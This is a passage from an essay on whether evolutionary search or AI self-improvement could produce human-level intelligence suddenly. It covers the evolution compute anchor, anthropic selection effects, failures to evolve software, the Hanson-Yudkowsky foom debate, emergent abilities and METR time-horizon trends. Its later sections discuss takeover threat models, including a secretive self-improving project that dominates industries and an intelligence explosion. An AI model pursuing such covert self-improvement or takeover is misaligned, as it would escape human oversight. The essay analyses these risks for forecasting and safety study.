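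In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation such a world would add. Running the hardware for one Minecraft world for a billion years takes about 5 × 10^27 operations, and running the hardware for a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere takes about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41, but a single Minecraft world couldn't hold 10^21 worms. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computation as one copy of the game, the total would be 5 × 10^48. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world that could produce intelligence before giving up.

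Shulman and Bostrom had expected the environment to matter less. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning instead of the fast instincts and sharp eyesight that a copy of nature would reward, and it might need far less computation. They accept that simulating an environment down to the smallest particles would be infeasible, but see no reason to think intelligence requires it.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by a blogger, Meandering Moose, who allowed one operation per second for every atom in 10^10 people, multiplied by a million for other life and the environment, and arrived at 10^60. They think one operation per second per atom is far too few, because atoms interact, but they also doubt that every atom in every person mattered.

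Ege Erdil started from energy instead. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At the temperature of outer space, that is enough for 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then cut this figure by roughly eleven orders of magnitude, because one operation takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth is about a hundred times as warm as space. Over a billion years, this leaves 10^45 operations.

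Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human brain, and then with that of the whole human body.

| What the estimate counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Energy, at the efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10^40 |
| Energy, at the efficiency of the human brain | 6 × 10^40 |
| Brains, mostly like those of nematodes (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Brains, from 10^25 neurons | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
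| Energy, reduced from Landauer's limit (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Atoms in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

They regard the first two figures as upper bounds on the information that evolution processed, since most animals probably process it less efficiently than people do. But a simulation of evolution could need more computation than these bounds suggest. Simulating even a falling stone requires calculations that the stone itself doesn't perform, and Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. Their method also relies on an uncertain estimate of how many operations a human brain performs. The closeness of the first three rows is therefore weaker support for 10^41 than it seems.

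### The largest training runs

In 2020 the most advanced language model, GPT-3, took about 10^23 operations to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a leading model in 2026 would take roughly 2 × 10^26 operations to train. This is an extrapolation, but even a tenfold error would hardly matter here.

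Cotra's 10^41 is about 5 × 10^14 times as large. If training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach it in about 26 years, but part of that growth comes from companies spending more and training for longer, and neither can increase indefinitely. If only hardware improved, at the rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed, closing the gap would take about a century.

Comparing speeds gives a similar result. A machine that completed 2 × 10^26 operations in three months would perform about 2.5 × 10^19 per second, some 2,500 times as many as the K computer. For that machine to simulate the evolution of human-level intelligence, an engineer would have to cut the computation by about 15 orders of magnitude with the simplest neuron models, and by about 25 with the most detailed ones. Shulman and Bostrom considered reductions of both sizes possible, so the third premise could already be true, though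 nobody has shown that such reductions can be achieved.

Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's own text gives 10^41. Its retrospective judges that Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. It attributes the error mainly to the assumption that better algorithms would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the real figure was around 200 per cent. The choice of anchors mattered much less because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out.

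By late 2026, language models could do many tasks that take a skilled person a day, and training them had taken far less computation than the evolution anchor. This fits Cotra's use of the anchor as an upper limit. It doesn't show how much computation evolution would need to do the same, because developers trained the models with gradients on a vast amount of human writing, a product of human intelligence that a rerun of evolution would have to produce for itself.

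### The luck that every observer has had

All these figures are for running Earth's history once. If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, one run would probably not be enough. With a success rate of one in a million, an engineer would need about a million runs on average, and Cotra's 10^41 operations would become 10^47.

Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but we cannot infer from this how often it does so. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. Every intelligent observer would still find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, because the other planets have no observers. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It undermines the second premise, that intelligence was not hard to evolve because evolution produced it.

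Whether our existence is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves depends on a disputed question about probability. Imagine a universe in which a million planets have life. If intelligence evolves easily, it appears on one planet in ten, giving 100,000 civilisations. If it is hard to evolve, it appears on one planet in a million, giving one civilisation. Suppose the two possibilities seem equally likely before we consider that we exist.

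Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of actual observers, such as all intelligent beings. In both cases, every member of that group lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so you were certain to observe this and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. If all civilisations are the same size, the easy case has 100,000 times as many observers in your position, and the odds become 100,000 to 1 in its favour. If the rate in the hard case were as low as one in 10^1000, someone who accepted SIA would dismiss that case even if other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

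This seems too much to learn from merely existing. SIA also implies, for example, that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept such consequences, and for them the second premise is well supported.

Even so, SIA doesn't imply that one run would be enough. An advanced civilisation might simulate huge numbers of conscious observers. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of the available resources, making intelligence still easier to evolve would add few observers, so SIA would give little further reason to think it is that easy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

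### Octopuses and locks

Someone who accepts only SSA has to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Any step our ancestors needed will appear in our history, however unlikely it was, but the same step need not have happened in other lineages. If an ability arose separately in several lineages, it is probably not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. One crow, called Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases are evidence against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal takes extraordinary luck.

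In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that the evidence from these animals leaves open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The final step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be hard. Or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and passed this trait to all its descendants. Nervous systems of this kind evolved only once on Earth, so their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The absence of a second human-level species is not much evidence either way, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

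The timing of intelligence on Earth is another clue to how hard it is to evolve. It took over 4 billion years to appear, and by recent estimates the planet will become uninhabitable in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter, who used an older estimate of about 10 billion years for Earth's habitable period, pointed out that nothing obviously ties the time evolution needs to how long a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than that, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it typically takes far longer, it will still evolve on a few planets while they are habitable, often late in that period. Carter concluded that the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet like ours is probably very small.

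The same reasoning limits how many very unlikely steps evolution can have taken. Robin Hanson, an economist, compares evolution to someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some locks would take seconds on average and others 10 or 100 hours. Among the rare people who succeed, all the hard locks take about equally long, because anyone who spent much longer on one of them ran out of time. The time left at the end is also about as long as it took to open one hard lock.

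The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. If planets are habitable for 5.5 billion years, the fraction of successful planets that finish within the first 4.4 billion is therefore (4.4/5.5)^*n*.

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Evolution on Earth therefore probably didn't involve dozens of hard steps, and at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. Winners spend about as long on a lock that would take a million years on average as on one that would take ten hours. A single step with a chance of one in 10^20 would fit the table just as well as an easier one, and would multiply the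 computation needed to rerun evolution by 10^20.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil tried to quantify this using a model of Hanson's in which advanced civilisations are rare and spread through space. The resulting adjustment adds as much as six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor. It adds nothing if everything relevant to general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years, as Erdil also argues, because the model places the last hard step around 300 million years ago. In that case, an engineer could start the simulation with animals that already had good brains, provided someone knew how to build such an animal.

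### The failure to evolve software

In 2018 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked why nobody uses evolution to write software if it is such a powerful method. The question came from an April Fools' joke that Google was dismissing its programmers because it could now evolve its programs. Several journalists had asked for interviews about the story.

Yampolskiy counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that nobody had evolved such a program from scratch without human help. He rejected several explanations, including incompetent researchers, poor fitness functions and environments that were too simple. The two he kept were a shortage of computing power, based partly on Shulman and Bostrom's figures, and a space of programs too large and broken up for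 evolution to search. For the same reason, he thought it unlikely that anyone would evolve a highly intelligent and dangerous agent, though he made an exception for evolving neural networks.

One of Yampolskiy's examples is a system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and about 6 million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". The second message is 15 characters longer, so pure guessing, even with only 26 letters to choose from, would have taken about 10^21 times as much effort. The number of generations rose only about a thousandfold, which suggests that Yampolskiy was wrong to think "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a more accurate title for the work. Selection clearly made the search faster, presumably because a partly correct message earned a partial score, but the people who wrote the fitness function already knew the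 message.

Results from evolved circuits fit Yampolskiy's main observation. Starting from random circuits, evolution has produced multipliers of up to 5 bits, and its results on much larger designs came from starting with working circuits. His explanation is less convincing, because it combines two causes with different consequences. If the only problem were a shortage of computing power, faster machines would steadily solve it, but they hardly help if the fitness landscape has wide gaps, because the computation needed then grows exponentially.

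He was also too quick to dismiss the fitness function as an obstacle. He argued that human programmers also have to turn a specification into code, but a programmer can read the specification, while an evolutionary algorithm receives only a score. A programmer can write the XOR of a hundred inputs in a minute, but an evolutionary algorithm has to find it through a search that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

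The failures are also weak evidence about a search as large as nature's. One of the longest runs in the circuit literature, for a 4-bit multiplier, took 643 million generations. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A method that fails after a billion trials might still succeed after 10^30, but running that many trials to check is not feasible.

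Even if evolution fails to produce source code, it may still work for other kinds of design. Changing one symbol in a program often stops it from running, while slightly changing one weight in a neural network usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a language model from random weights, and this model is perhaps the closest thing to a counterexample. But it predicts text so weakly that an experienced programmer could probably match it in under an hour with a table of which letters tend to follow which, so it may not pass Yampolskiy's test.

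Since 2018, people have begun to evolve useful software with systems such as AlphaEvolve. These systems don't meet Yampolskiy's challenge, because a language model trained on human code writes the mutations and people supply the starting program. His claim about evolution from scratch still stands, but it is less reassuring now that nobody has to start from scratch. He expected roughly this order of events, writing that evolved software was more likely to be a product of advanced AI than its cause. However, he imagined the AI judging the programs, and in AlphaEvolve it mainly writes them.

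## Do these limits make sudden machine intelligence unlikely?

Yampolskiy's doubt about evolving a dangerous agent resembles one from 1998, when Taubes discussed with Thompson and Inman Harvey whether anyone could evolve a conscious machine. Both thought it might happen, but not soon. Harvey said, "Evolution isn't any swift magic," and expected the search to take longer the more components and connections the machine needed. Thompson guessed that it would take "a hell of a long time" and added that nobody knew how to do it, even if the experimenters could live long enough to see the result.

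They were talking about consciousness, but the point about components applies just as well to intelligence. It can be extended into an argument against sudden emergence:

1. The number of trials an evolutionary search needs grows much faster than the size of the system it has to find.
2. Human-level intelligence needs a very large system.
3. Evolving it would therefore take an enormous number of trials.
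4. A search that needs so many trials can't produce its result without warning.
5. So human-level intelligence will not appear suddenly from an evolutionary run.

Harvey and Thompson went only as far as the third step.

### Trials and size

Results from searches that start at random support the first premise well. Adding one bit to a multiplier made the search many times longer, and CGP never found a 30-input parity circuit. Whether small steps are rewarded matters at least as much as problem size. In Avida, EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded.

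The number of trials does not always rise steeply with problem size, though. On OneMax it grows only slightly faster than the length of the string, and linkage learning keeps the growth modest even on deceptive traps. Qiu and colleagues adjusted billions of parameters with far fewer evaluations than it took to evolve a 5-bit multiplier. The number of trials depends less on the number of parts than on how many parts must change together before the score improves, and on how much of the solution the starting point already contains. Nobody knows how many parts must change together in the case of intelligence.

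The second premise looks safer, but a search for something that can learn may be much smaller than a search for everything it will eventually know. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, according to the figures in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, so there are more than 10,000 synapses for each bit. Evolution didn't choose those synapses one by one. The genotype is an indirect encoding, in which genes set out how a brain grows and learns, and experience then shapes its connections.

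The last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence may have needed especially little new design. Yudkowsky points out that human brains look mostly like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, which leaves little time for long chains of mutations in which each depends on the one before. If this is right, a search that had reached the level of a chimpanzee would already have found most of the design that human intelligence needs.

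Natural evolution produced intelligence in a finite number of trials, but that doesn't show we could run that many. Estimates of the computation required are 10^41 operations or more, and because of the selection effect, we can't tell how lucky our ancestors were.

### Slow searches can end suddenly

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it assumes that a slow search is gradual. At a million evaluations a second, a computer takes about six days on average to find a hidden 40-bit target, and the score stays at zero until the last evaluation. OneMax with 1,000 bits takes only about a sixtieth of a second, but the score climbs gradually through some 500 points.

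The premises also conflict with each other. The best evidence that evolution needs a huge number of trials comes from problems such as XOR, where partial solutions are not rewarded. On these problems, success would come without warning. Where small steps are rewarded, an observer can watch the progress, but the search is also far more likely to be feasible. This is only a tendency, since LeadingOnes is much slower than OneMax but just as gradual.

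Gradual progress can also happen too quickly for people to react. Thompson could follow his tone discriminator's progress on an oscilloscope because each evaluation lasted five seconds. At a million evaluations per second, the whole search would have taken a fifth of a second. People could also miss gradual progress by tracking the wrong measure. In the Z80 soups, for example, the number of solved polynomials fell before it rose.

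The limits support a claim about how likely evolutionary search is to produce intelligence. If intelligence were a long hidden target, evolving it from random code would be a negligible risk, but only because the search would almost certainly fail. If the search did succeed, nothing would make intelligence emerge gradually.

Even this reassurance applies only to searches that start from scratch. When evolution starts from a capable language model or a working program, most of the trials have in effect already happened. The best programs in Pelleriti's recorded runs were typically only a few edits away from the starting program, and such a short search has few intermediate stages to observe.

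### A weak designer

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution is slow, and draws almost the opposite conclusion from it. His 2007 blog post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses two standard formulas from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fraction *s* more offspring than the others, in a population of *N*:

probability of spreading through the population ≈ 2*s*

generations needed to spread ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

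A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large by natural standards, dies out 94 per cent of the time. If it does spread, it takes 875 generations in a population of 500,000. A second mutation that helps only in combination with the first is unlikely to spread until the first is common. While one individual in a hundred carries the first, a 5 per cent advantage from the second averages out at 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. Yudkowsky writes that a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

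The formulas don't carry over directly to evolutionary algorithms because, as one reader objected below the post, the programmer can set how fast a good mutation spreads. On the Royal Road, winning strings even spread too fast. Finding improvements is usually the main difficulty.

Yudkowsky seems to have had this in mind too. In a comment that appears to be his, he writes that genetic algorithms are adequate for designing algorithms of a few dozen lines, but fail on anything larger because of an exponential explosion. Another reader remembered a fellow student who ran a genetic algorithm on an FPGA. Once the system worked, it took half a semester to evolve a circuit that passed seven input bits to seven outputs in the right order.

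Yudkowsky concludes that if a process as weak as evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers, who can plan ahead, should find the task easier at every stage, although evolution has a long head start. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times because half a wheel is of little use, but which any engineer can imagine whole. A step that was extremely hard for evolution may therefore be easy for a designer.

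Yudkowsky also expects the last step to human-level intelligence to be short. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If engineers took eighty years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to reach the human level, because the small final step would then have been harder than everything before it.

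The weak point in the comparison with human evolution is what evolution was selecting for. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that chimpanzees are so much worse at technology than humans partly because nothing had selected their ancestors for it, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness throughout development. If so, AI could improve gradually even though the fossil record seems to show a leap. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably intensified, but he doubts that this explains the whole gap, since mutations that depended on earlier ones still had to spread one after another.

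The comparison with animals has also proved a poor guide to the order of events. Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, a machine that matches *Homo erectus* on most tasks without resembling one inside, as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. Language models are closer to this exception. They learned from human writing and never passed through a stage with the abilities of a mouse or an ape, so the time between those stages in nature is weak evidence of how fast they will improve.

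### Many small insights

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their blogs about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep them secret, improve them in a rapid cycle, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

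Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start on self-improving tools were enough to take over the world, this team should have been a good candidate. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he doesn't think the team missed some key idea.

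Yudkowsky replied that history does contain takeovers, including the one by human brains. In his view, brains succeeded where Engelbart failed because the output of the process fed back quickly into the process itself. Engelbart's tools made his colleagues somewhat more productive but didn't give them better brains.

Part of the disagreement resembles the question about fitness landscapes. Hanson lists "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, among the things that let one competitor pull far ahead. A lumpy problem is like Jump, where success depends on one rare change, and Hanson's picture of ordinary technology is closer to OneMax. He adds that competitors copy each other, which has no counterpart in a single evolutionary run. Leaks and shared standards kept any one group from monopolising farming or industry.

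Engelbart is only one case, and his tools still needed people to do the thinking. Hanson's argument also mainly concerns whether one group could get far ahead of the others. The whole world could go through a very fast transition together, and he accepts that up to three bursts of mutual improvement have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

### Doubts about self-improvement

In the best-known version of Yudkowsky's feedback, a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the idea have not justified the growth it requires. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite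 at 18 months.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that so extraordinary a claim needs unusually strong evidence. The others are about what slows growth down:

- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow component can hold up the rest. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole is only ten times as fast.
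- Chips need energy, factories and materials, and their transistors are approaching the size of atoms.
- Performance rises more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

The last of these depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

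The other reasons are strong objections to growth that continues over many orders of magnitude, but weaker ones to a sudden arrival at the human level, because diminishing returns might not set in until well above that level. Thorstad is willing to grant such an arrival for the sake of argument.

The evidence on self-improvement so far shows feedback but no explosion. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only slowly while using the same language model throughout. Laboratories can also change the model. Globaia reports that the evaluation organisation METR, in an assessment published in November 2026, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. METR cautioned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A doubling is large for an industry but far short of Bostrom's curve.

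### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Developers trained the strongest AI systems of 2026 with gradients, which carry far more information than scores do, so the limits on evolutionary search are weak evidence about them. Whether these systems gain abilities suddenly is a separate question that researchers can study directly.

A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it, but particular abilities don't always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't.

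| Task | First model to succeed | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

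The last task shows that performance that stays flat as models grow can be misleading. GPT-3's developers saw no progress on it at any size, and suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM had the same general design and succeeded once it was large enough.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparently sudden gains in ability to the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if all five are right.

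| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact answers | Average number of correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 4.95 |

The last column rises steadily with the first, while the middle column stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. Thompson's first fitness function also gave no partial credit.

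This explains many jumps well, but usefulness may still arrive abruptly even if a finer measure would have shown earlier progress. A sum with one wrong digit, for example, is no use to an accountant. Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two large sets of exam questions using different measures, including the probability they gave to the correct answer. On every measure, performance improved only after the average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain point.

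### Luck in training

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The groups remained separate under a continuous measure of error.

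As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen repeated failures and then a sudden success. That jump was real, but the size at which it happened depended partly on luck. The whole population also changed abruptly at a minimum size, since no model below it succeeded and a few just above it did very well. That minimum was far smaller than the size at which most models succeeded, so training several small models could reveal an ability before it became typical.

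Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when its performance jumps. They used saved copies of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, from ten training runs at each size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did, and the point in training when models learned it varied widely from run to run. The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed tiny for a long time, then jumped between two saved copies.

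The leap coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words a model uses. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the model just after the leap into the model just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the obstacle had been learning which earlier words to use.

They then made up a task in which they could easily control the obstacle. The model was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each the XOR of three of the first 16, without being given which three. The error stayed flat for long periods and fell in steps as the model learned one output bit after another. With 32 bits, and XORs of a moderate number of inputs, the models made no progress. Gradient training therefore also has trouble with the kind of problem that defeats evolution. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards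 the right inputs, it learned the 16-bit task smoothly and almost at once.

These experiments involve small models and narrow skills, and the question is still open for large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports disagreement over whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

### Broad ability since 2019

A machine with human-level intelligence would need many skills, and jumps in separate skills tend to average out if they come at different times. A single test can't show this averaging. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a model scores close to 0 per cent on a test that is too hard for it and close to 100 per cent on one that is too easy, so a test measures progress only in between. Researchers get round this limit by putting many tests and models on one scale.

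One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. In a separate analysis of four measures of progress, Epoch AI found that three had sped up. A one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep, fitted those three best. The new training method did produce a break in the trend, but it started from models that were already capable.

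METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for the more recent models. Globaia reports that the horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, which is about fifteen doublings in seven years, although METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

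Some of the smoothness may come from METR's method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's formula for turning successes and failures into a time horizon makes a steady trend almost inevitable. METR notes that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Still, a model that went from helpless to human-level in one step would have shown up on either scale, and no such model has appeared.

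A steady trend can still leave little time to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models take about three years to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour week. If it doubles every three and a half months, they take about a year and a half.
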